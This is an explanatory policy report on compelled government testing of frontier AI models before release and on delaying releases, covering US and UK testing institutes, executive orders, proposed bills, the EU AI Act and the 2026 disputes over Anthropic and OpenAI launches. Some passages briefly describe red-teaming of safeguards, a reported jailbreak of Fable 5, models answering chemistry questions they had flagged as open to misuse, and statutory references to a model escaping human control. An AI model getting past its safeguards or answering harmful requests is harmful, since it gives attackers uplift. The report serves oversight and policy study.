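# Should governments be able to compel access to AI models before release, and to delay the release?

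## What access do governments have now, and what would compulsion add?

Pre-deployment access means that government testers can use an artificial intelligence (AI) model before its developer releases it to customers or the public. In the United States and the United Kingdom, developers give this access voluntarily, and no statute requires them to. In 2026, members of Congress and advocacy groups proposed making it compulsory, and some of these proposals would also let the government delay or forbid a release. A legislature could grant the power to test without the power to delay, so the case for or against a proposal depends a good deal on which powers it includes.

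### Models, weights and tests

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Anthropic's Mythos and Google's Gemini 4 Argon are examples from 2026. Developers make these models by running huge amounts of text and other data through a computer program and adjusting billions of numbers inside it, called the model weights, until its answers improve. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so many developers keep the weights of their best models on servers they control, and customers send in questions and get answers back. Others publish their weights for anyone to download.

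Developers have to test a model after training to find out what it can do. A dangerous-capability test measures how much a model could help somebody cause serious harm, usually through a cyberattack or a chemical or biological weapon. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a recent one, DualChem, which Scale AI built with the US government's testing office. It has 600 chemistry questions that experts selected and PhD-level reviewers checked. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, since the same procedure can yield a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale wanted to learn about "uplift", meaning the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows.

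Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. They were right about half the time, and the best was right about 67% of the time. Models often flagged a question as open to misuse and then answered it anyway. Scale keeps the questions out of circulation because a model that was trained on a test can score well without having the skill. The scores are direct evidence only of what a model knows about chemistry, not of whether a novice using it could make anything.

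A tester could buy a subscription after release, but the model may already have caused harm by then. The public product is also harder to test for dangerous capabilities, because developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that these safeguards can hide how capable the model really is, and that limits on use can leave a tester with too few runs for a statistically sound result.

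A tester with early access can ask for a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or switched off. The tester can run dangerous-capability tests on that version to estimate what the model could do for an attacker who got past the safeguards. The tester can then attack the protected version to learn how hard the safeguards are to get past, and before customers get the model, the developer can fix any weaknesses the tester finds.

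Charnock and colleagues classify access to AI models by depth. With black-box access, the tester sends questions and reads the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning text. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigned to possible next words. White-box access opens the whole model, and the tester can train it further to check for hidden abilities. The time allowed before release also varies, from none to more than 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators usually get black-box access, and for days rather than weeks. For example, the UK's government testers and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a statute required "access" without specifying the depth, the time and the information that must come with the model, a developer could comply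 by allowing four days of questions and answers.

### What governments get by agreement

The US government tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026 the administration had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though most documents from that year call it CAISI. Companies' cooperation has been voluntary since the office began. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that leading companies agreed under Biden to share details of their models with it.

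In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These brought the number of participating developers to five. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements from 2024, which they renegotiated, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. NIST said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It also said that developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, that evaluators from other agencies may take part, and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

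The count of 40 shows that the arrangement is in routine use. It is weaker evidence about testing before release, because the agreements also cover assessment after release and NIST did not say how many of the 40 came before it. The count also doesn't show how long the testers had, or whether a developer ever changed its plans because of what they found.

CAISI cannot compel developers to give it access to a model. Its mandate, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, is to establish "voluntary agreements" with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that Congress has never formally authorised the office. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*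 adds that nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to heed its findings.

Several legislators want to establish CAISI in law, but two of their proposals would leave developers as free to refuse a test as they are now. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026, would write the office into law and authorise $100 million a year for it, but its guidelines and standards would stay voluntary. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a narrower House bill, would let CAISI continue roughly its current work with more stability, according to Transformer.

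An American developer breaks no federal law by declining to sign a testing agreement or by releasing a model that no government tester has examined. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, invites developers to provide up to 30 days' early access and expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing. Mondaq's legal commentary *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* judged that participation could still prove close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks harming its reputation and drawing the attention of national-security officials. Developers that refuse testing also remain subject to laws written for other purposes, such as export controls.

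Britain also relies on agreement, but from a weaker position because no major developer is based there. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the government set up in November 2023, tests models before release but cannot require a company to share one. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes it as dependent on the companies' goodwill. In September 2026, reports appeared that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. UK AISI disclosed in a letter that month that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. In October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to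 safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports the interruption and Narayan's remark that a country reliant on other people's technology must be clear-eyed about how permanent such an outcome is.

The British government has no frontier AI bill. In October it promised new protections against AI threats. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, summed up the promises in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* as "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

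### From voluntary access to release authority

Compelled access means pre-deployment access that the law requires, with penalties for refusal. It might change little from month to month for the five companies that already work with CAISI. But a statute would cover developers that have signed no agreement (Meta was not among the five in May), and it would still apply if a company or an administration changed its mind. It could also set the terms publicly. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the voluntary framework the White House completed in August was still unpublished.

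A British statute would do less for British testers. It could make access a condition of offering a model in the United Kingdom, but it is hard to see how it could compel access to a model that an American company or the American government chose to keep in the United States.

None of this gives a government any say over the release. That requires further powers, which the table lists from lightest to heaviest. The last column matters because testing offices are small and deadlines slip.

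| Power | Who must act | Who decides on release | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | Nobody; the developer may offer the model | The developer | Release goes ahead |
| Duty to notify | The developer must report the model, or its own test results | The developer | Release goes ahead |
| Compelled access | The developer must let government testers use the model | The developer | Release goes ahead |
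| Compelled access with a hold period | The developer must give access and then wait | The developer, once the period ends | Release goes ahead when time runs out |
| Release authority: refusal before release | Under a licence, the developer must apply; under a veto, the government must object | The government | A licence keeps the model off the market; a veto lapses |
| Release authority: order to stop after release | The government must issue the order | The government | The model stays available |

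A duty to notify has an American precedent. In January 2024 the Biden administration moved to make developers report their safety test results under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). President Trump revoked the underlying executive order a year later. The Great American AI Act would similarly require large developers to report critical safety incidents to the government. In both cases officials learn only what the developer has found and chosen to write down, so even an accurate report will be of little use if the developer never ran the right test.

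Compelled access addresses that weakness by letting officials run their own tests. Private evaluators could do some of the same work, but a developer can limit what they see or stop using them, as the Associated Press observes. Compelled access does not by itself delay a release, so a developer could go ahead even if testers found something alarming just before the launch. A developer that refused access altogether would break the law and face a penalty, but it could still release the model unless the statute made access a condition of release.

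The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would impose a hold period, a fixed time after notice to the government during which the developer may not release the model. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, access to each covered model, meaning one that meets the bill's threshold. The NSA would have 30 days to examine it, with a possible 30 more. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, deployment would generally depend on the developer carrying out the NSA's recommendations. The power to set such conditions goes further than a hold period and amounts to release authority.

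Release authority is the legal power to refuse, condition or reverse a release. Before release, it can take the form of a licence, where the developer needs approval, or a veto, where the release goes ahead unless the government objects in time. If the office responsible is overworked, a licence keeps the developer waiting, while a veto lets an untested model go to market. An order to stop comes later, when the model is already in use. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on a House bill of July 2026 that would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models. Such an order can work on a model that runs on its developer's servers, but it can do very little about published weights. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for download in June 2026, and no government can recall those copies.

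Experts already treat testing AI models as separate from controlling their release. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a comparative index, scores pre-deployment assessment under one heading and puts approval requirements and suspension arrangements under another. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists statutory powers for model access and the power to stop as separate gaps in British law.

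In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed compulsory testing without a power to delay release. It urged the Trump administration to vet frontier models for cyberattack and weapons-development capabilities before they reach the public. CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* reports that the rules would cover companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing power to train frontier models, or that earn at least $500 million a year from AI. CAISI would lead the development of the mandatory requirements, and Congress would create a permanent office in the Commerce Department to enforce them. A company whose model failed would lose its eligibility for government contracts, but could still sell the model to everyone else on the planned date. A developer with large defence contracts might well hold a failed model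 back, while one that sells only to consumers would have much less reason to.

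## What happened when the US government delayed releases without a statute?

In the spring and summer of 2026, the US government stopped Anthropic from widening access to one frontier model, forced two more of its models offline after launch, and persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of another model to a short list of customers. Congress had passed no law on the release of AI models. Officials mostly made requests, but once used export controls, which restrict what Americans may supply to foreigners.

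### The refusal over Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. The model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic thought the model was too dangerous for general release and instead let a few dozen technology and security companies use it under a programme called Project Glasswing. This gave defenders a head start on finding and repairing flaws.

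When Anthropic wanted to admit more companies, the White House refused, and Anthropic complied. The blogger thezvi, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, doubted that officials had the legal authority to refuse, but thought it would have been unwise for Anthropic to test this. The European Union had been pressing Anthropic to admit its key firms, and thezvi could not tell whether the White House was worried about security or wanted to punish the Europeans. The policy commentator Neil Chilson, cited in the same post, thought this refusal did little harm, but warned that such informal decisions favour well-connected companies and can be worse than formal regulation.

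The refusal is good evidence that a developer will obey the White House without a legal order. It is weaker evidence that the delay made anyone safer, because keeping defenders out also leaves their software unrepaired. A statute that imposed a hold period only on public releases would not have covered the decision, because Anthropic was adding selected customers to a restricted programme.

### Executive Order 14409

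President Trump signed the order on 2 June. Tom's Hardware reports that an early draft would have made government review mandatory. It also reports that a draft Trump abandoned in May would have given the government 90 days with each model. The final White House text made review voluntary and cut the period to 30 days.

Section 3, which deals with releases, gave a group of agencies 60 days to build a classified process for testing how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model has reached it, after consulting other officials. Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order.

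The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

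The 30 days therefore come before the partner stage, and the order sets no limit on how long that stage lasts. A developer that allowed the full review and then a month of partner access would release the model to the public 60 days after handing it over. Officials also help choose the partners, which gives them influence over who gets a commercial advantage. According to Tom's Hardware, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that this could let an administration use the process against companies it was in conflict with. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

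Under the final clause of section 3, nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only section 3. The order's general provisions leave every department's existing legal powers intact and prevent anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court. A developer can therefore refuse a review without breaching the order, but it cannot rely on the order if an agency takes action against it under another law.

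The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that voluntary review could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part or agencies drew the criteria too narrowly, and that the review period might be too short to identify the risks. By the time it was published on 9 July, the administration had shown that it could restrict a model without relying on the order.

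### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model for the general public. It used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, a more capable version for vetted users, but had extra safeguards against misuse. At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off both models from every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to a law-firm commentary on Mondaq, the company had 90 minutes to comply with the order, which was the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

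Anthropic could not tell its American customers from its foreign ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting past the model's safeguards. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had raised concerns with the White House.

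Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a weakness this narrow, no developer could launch anything. But it also said that government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent statutory process.

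Commerce let a limited group of vetted users back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic began restoring public access the next day, 19 days after the letter. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic had agreed, in return for the lifting of the controls, to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more widely with the government. Anthropic worked with officials to train a new classifier, a filter that detects and blocks the behaviour described in the Amazon report. Requests that the filter blocks now go to Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

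It is hard to know whether the government was right to act. Anthropic had an interest in calling the flaw trivial, and the government gave little public explanation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026), but other developers could not test a model against that standard. The new classifier may have made Fable 5 safer, but if Anthropic is right that the blocked behaviour was routine defensive work, the gain was small and some legitimate users got worse answers.

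The shutdown was so broad largely because of the law the government chose. Export controls restrict access by nationality, so legally any American, even a criminal, could have kept using Fable 5, but in practice hundreds of millions of people lost access. A statute written for AI models could have let officials order something narrower, such as blocking one type of request while leaving the rest of the service running. The shutdown also hurt allied governments that were using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own critical systems. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, called the move "baffling", since the same administration had been willing to loosen controls on advanced chips for China.

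A pre-release test might not have prevented the dispute either. Anthropic says that it, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of the model's cyber capabilities. The alarming report still reached officials within days of the launch. A hold period can give testers more time, but some problems will only appear once the public is using a model, and a government would need a power to act after release to deal with those.

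Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, though Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, did challenge the directive in court.

### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone at once. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government had asked for a slower release, and that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during a preview. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that the request came out of talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Both are White House policy offices that don't issue licences.

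The preview opened on 26 June. OpenAI's public statement was milder than Altman's message to staff. The company said it had shared its partners' participation with the government, but did not say that officials were approving each one. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, and general release followed on 9 July.

The 13-day delay was well within the 30 days that the order allows for government review alone. It shows that a large developer can stage a launch at the government's request without losing months. But officials had no duty to disclose what they tested, so outsiders cannot tell whether they found a danger or merely waited. One case also cannot establish how long reviews would take under a statute. An agency with several models in the queue and a legal right to 30 days might well use all 30.

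The request also left basic procedural questions open. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that nobody had defined when the time limit started, what could justify extending it or what would happen when it expired. She counts roughly 100 organisations with approved access to frontier models and finds no published criteria for choosing them, so a researcher or small company that wanted to join had no standard to apply under.

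### The unpublished framework

The framework that the June order called for might have answered these questions. *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (The News International, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that officials and companies were negotiating in early July over benchmarks, timelines and who could have access. The administration met its 1 August deadline. It then declined to disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

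The order classifies the benchmarking process but does not require the framework to be secret. De Mooy argues that the government could keep its tests secret and still publish the threshold that triggers a review. Export-control rules have worked this way for decades. The government's methods of assessment stay classified, but the limits, such as on the length of an encryption key, are public, so a developer can work out in advance whether the rules apply to its product.

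Secrecy also favours the largest companies. In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reports that officials had shown the framework in advance mainly to big developers and had largely left out those that publish their models openly. Open developers particularly need to know the rules, because they cannot take a release back.

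By 13 October the White House had still not published the text. Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* which models the text covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question directly concerned British testers, whose access to new American models had been interrupted.

### The de facto licensing argument

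Under de facto licensing, developers wait for the government's consent although no law requires it. Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that this is now happening. Officials set the standards for new models, help decide who gets them early, and decide when the public can have them. Conner says that no single step created a licensing system, but that together the steps amount to one. The export-control directive is the threat behind it. Two weeks after Anthropic lost two models to it overnight, OpenAI agreed to limit its launch.

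The administration says that participation is voluntary and that the company decides whether to release. The order supports this, since it contains no penalty for refusing a review. The government asked OpenAI to hold back, and OpenAI agreed. Some in the industry also accepted that the order was voluntary. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* reports that Victoria Espinel of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcomed its "voluntary and phased approach".

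Conner overstates one part of the case when he calls the directive a "stark contradiction" of the clause that disclaims licensing. The clause only limits what officials can do under section 3, and the directive rested on export-control powers that the order did not change. The directive is also hard to explain as punishment for disobedience, because Anthropic had accepted the refusal over Mythos Preview and given the government an early look at Fable 5 before it lost the model.

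If anything, this increases the pressure on other developers. A company that watched the episode could conclude that sharing a model with testers offers little protection, and that getting a clear yes from the White House before launching is safer. OpenAI waited for one, or at least did not launch broadly until the day after it came. Its motives are not public, and it may have shared the government's worries about cyberattacks. Still, the sequence fits Conner's account better than the administration's. His account is weaker when he extends it beyond this case, because the evidence of a developer waiting for launch approval comes mainly from one model, and outsiders cannot tell whether consent has become a standing requirement without the text of the framework.

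This kind of system imposes the main burden of licensing, the wait, without the protections a licensing law would normally include. Developers had no published test to meet, no deadline after which they could go ahead, and no clear way to appeal short of a lawsuit. That is a reasonable argument for legislation, and Conner himself accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model. But a new statute would not by itself end the informal pressure. An administration could approve a model under the statute and then use export controls to restrict it the following week. Conner wants disclosure and access to the courts to apply to any restriction "regardless of the authority used". Without a provision like that, a statute might only add another way to delay a release.

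### The accord and the task force

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* describes a one-page document that asks each company for internal controls, an internal safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee to track whether problems get fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no enforceable duty, and none of the four measures is a government test before release. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

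Around the same time, Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to recommend what role the federal government should play. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that its charter relies on powers that agencies already have. The task force adopted the charter at a meeting on 15 October, starting a 120-day clock that runs until mid-February 2027. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that officials discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, but that the task force's leaders warned companies they would not tolerate late incident reports.

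Within a month, officials had softened their tone. At a meeting on 12 November, they urged agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, to encourage more companies to report them. Lutnick and two colleagues also discussed testing models before release, which would remain voluntary, as under the June order. An Egyptian report, Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, attributes both details to an anonymous official who spoke to Bloomberg. An administration spokesperson's account of the meeting, in CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, also focuses on getting companies to report attacks and share information about them.

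The administration was therefore focusing that autumn on learning about incidents after they happen, and it had not asked Congress for power over releases. Gottheimer and Lawler had introduced their mandatory-review bill two days before the November meeting. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Intelligence Committee.

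## Can testing be compulsory without a power to block release?

If a law compelled testing but gave the government no power over release, officials could publish their findings, warn the developer or refuse to buy the model, but the developer could still launch it. This might suit people who don't want to rely on developers' own tests but also don't want the government to have a veto.

It is fairly easy to write a law that requires testing without a power to block release, but harder to decide what should happen after a bad result. OpenAI's plan for a federal law would require government testing but give officials no formal way to stop a model. The FRONTIER Act (a House bill) and the European Union's AI Act rely mainly on other duties, but each includes a power to restrict a dangerous model.

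### OpenAI's blueprint

On 3 June, a day after Trump signed the executive order on voluntary review, OpenAI posted a plan for compulsory testing. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks Congress to make CAISI permanent and then to require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release. Testers would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains with the safeguards on. They could recommend changes, but could not "approve or block deployments".

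The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. The law would set CAISI a deadline, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff or computing power, the developer could release the model without penalty. The developer might therefore have to wait, but nobody could refuse the release. Updated versions of a tested model would need a new evaluation only if they crossed a set threshold, so that developers could keep making frequent small changes.

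OpenAI gives no figure for the deadline or for the threshold that would bring a model under the law, and it doesn't say who would decide that CAISI was ready. Compulsory testing would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, so it might never start if Congress underfunded the office. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of the blueprint, the think tank Institute for Security and Technology concludes that most of what the plan needs doesn't exist yet and that policymakers would have to build much of it.

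The blueprint also uses the government's buying power. Federal agencies would ban frontier systems from government devices unless they had undergone a recognised safety evaluation, and would not buy products that relied on unevaluated models for sensitive work. A developer could avoid the ban by having its model tested, even if the model did badly. The May proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation was tougher because it tied government contracts to the result.

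### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan reworked part of their June draft, the Great American AI Act, into a separate bill and introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page records that it went to two House committees the same day. The bill covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (individual calculations). It relies on developers' own reports and on private auditors, and would not require anyone to hand a model to a government tester.

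The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) text imposes more duties on bigger companies:

- Every developer of a covered model must publish its risk assessments by the time it deploys the model. It must also report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of model weights or a loss of control over the model, to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
- A developer that has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must also register with the department, publish a safety framework and follow it. An outside auditor checks each year that it does.
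- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period must also retain an "independent verification organization", a private assessor that the department licenses.

The auditor checks whether the company follows its own rules, while the assessor judges whether the rules are good enough. The bill's standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. The company must give the assessor access to its staff, systems and unredacted records. The assessor reports at least every six months, but its reports don't have to coincide with launches, so a company could release a new model between reports.

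If the assessor recommends corrective action, the company has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The assessor then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. A company that refuses to hire an assessor, denies it access or fails to respond can be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation. But the July text does not list failing to carry out the recommendations as a violation, so a company could apparently respond on time, receive an unfavourable opinion and proceed without being fined.

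Section 8 is much stronger because it would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving a weapon, an autonomous crime or an escape from human control. An assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the model to the secretary within 72 hours.

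The secretary could issue a provisional order, lasting at most 45 days, before anyone had completed a technical assessment. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. The bill would give the government the power to stop a model but would not make a government test compulsory, which is the reverse of what OpenAI proposed.

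Trahan published an outline of a revised bill on 19 November. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the revision would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, whereas the July version would have barred them from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covered. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the revision would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. It adds that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Democrats won both chambers in November, so she may not need many Republican votes in the House. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends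 in January, it will lapse and she would have to introduce it again.

### The European Commission's powers

The EU AI Act of 2024 is already law. It applies to general-purpose AI models offered in the European Union, wherever their developers are based, and puts heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the potential for serious, large-scale harm. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models below that threshold.

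A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will (Article 52). Under Article 55, the developer must run its own tests on the model, including attacks on its safeguards, and must reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The developer does not need the Commission's approval to put the model on the market.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate a model to check compliance when the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. It chooses which models to evaluate, so a model can reach customers without any official having tested it.

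Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties or, if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, to reduce that risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls these measures requests, but under Article 101 the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one, or that refuses access for an evaluation, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

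### If the developer ships anyway

Suppose testers find that a model gives novices real help in making a biological weapon, and the developer releases it anyway because a rival is about to launch. Under OpenAI's plan, the developer would not have broken any rule, as long as it had the model tested and published the findings along with its response to them.

Publicity would be the quickest source of pressure on a company. Business customers might stay away from a model that government testers had called dangerous, and employees and investors might object. But officials have the most reason to keep the most alarming details secret, since a precise account of what a model can do for an attacker would help attackers choose it. The FRONTIER Act lets companies redact audit reports to protect public safety and national security. A company might easily dismiss a vague public warning, as Anthropic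 did when it described the flaw in Fable 5 as minor.

A warning could also cost the developer money in court. In an American negligence case, a victim must generally show that the company failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm, and a government report that predicted the harm would be powerful evidence. OpenAI's blueprint opposes blanket protection from liability, and the FRONTIER Act leaves generally applicable state laws in place, though it protects licensed assessors from most lawsuits. The victim would still have to prove that the model made a difference to the attack, which might be very hard if the attacker also used textbooks and other models. And if a catastrophe cost more than the company was worth, a court could not make the company pay for all of it.

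Insurers could act sooner than courts. An insurer that read a bad evaluation could raise the premium, exclude that model from the policy or insist on better safeguards before launch. This would work best on a smaller developer whose customers or lenders expect it to be insured. None of the three designs requires insurance, so a rich developer could go without it.

Procurement would put little pressure on this developer. OpenAI's proposed ban would not apply to it, although an agency could still decide not to buy the model. The stricter rule from Americans for Responsible Innovation would make the loss of government contracts automatic, but that would matter only to a company that has them.

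A later order is the only one of these measures that could compel the developer to take the model down. In the United States, the commerce secretary could use section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, perhaps within days if an assessor raised the alarm. In Europe, the Commission could demand a recall, but it would normally need time to gather evidence, and the recall would cover only the European market. Unless the developer planned to publish the weights, the prospect of a recall could also change its decision to launch, because the developer would risk losing customers who had just built products on the model.

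These pressures would probably be enough for a cautious developer with a reputation to protect, which might well have fixed the problem without them. They are weakest against a company that is short of money, sells to the public and expects to gain an advantage by launching first. If the law is meant to restrain that company, testing and publication won't be enough.

### Too weak, or a licence in the making?

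Critics of OpenAI's plan quickly noticed this weakness. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thezvi quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who noted that it was unclear what should happen if the tests suggested that a model was too dangerous to deploy. thezvi welcomed much of the plan but thought that million-dollar fines would not restrain companies of this size, and that even billion-dollar fines probably wouldn't be enough on their own. He also worried that an administration might enforce the law selectively or not at all.

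*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a related complaint about the FRONTIER Act. It says the government would learn about many incidents, because three of the bill's four kinds of critical safety incident don't require any harm to have occurred, but officials could "still only act on large events". The July text supports this. It provides for an assessor's unfavourable opinion and for an emergency order, but contains no clear power to make a company fix a serious problem that falls short of an imminent catastrophe.

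thezvi doubts that the lack of a formal veto would matter in the worst cases. If a test came back "flashing red", he expects that the executive branch would act whether or not Congress had authorised it, and that the major developers would cooperate. The government's treatment of Fable 5 later that month fits this prediction. It is a reason to think that compulsory testing would have some force, but the force would come from officials improvising with laws written for other purposes, and a supporter of the middle position presumably wants to avoid that.

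The opposite objection is that compulsory testing would grow into licensing. A developer that must hand over its model and wait for a result may not dare to release it after a bad one. Dean Ball, whom thezvi also quotes, thought the choice of agency could prevent this. He approved of OpenAI's plan because a civilian office would do the testing, most of it unclassified, and he saw more danger in the classified process under Trump's order. Unclassified testing would make a bad result easier to challenge, but it would not stop an administration from privately pressuring a company afterward.

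The FRONTIER Act's history gives this objection some support. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the July bill cut the June draft's deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours and created the first federal registry of frontier developers. The November outline added more reporting and audits. The proposed duties grew twice in under six months, before any had become law.

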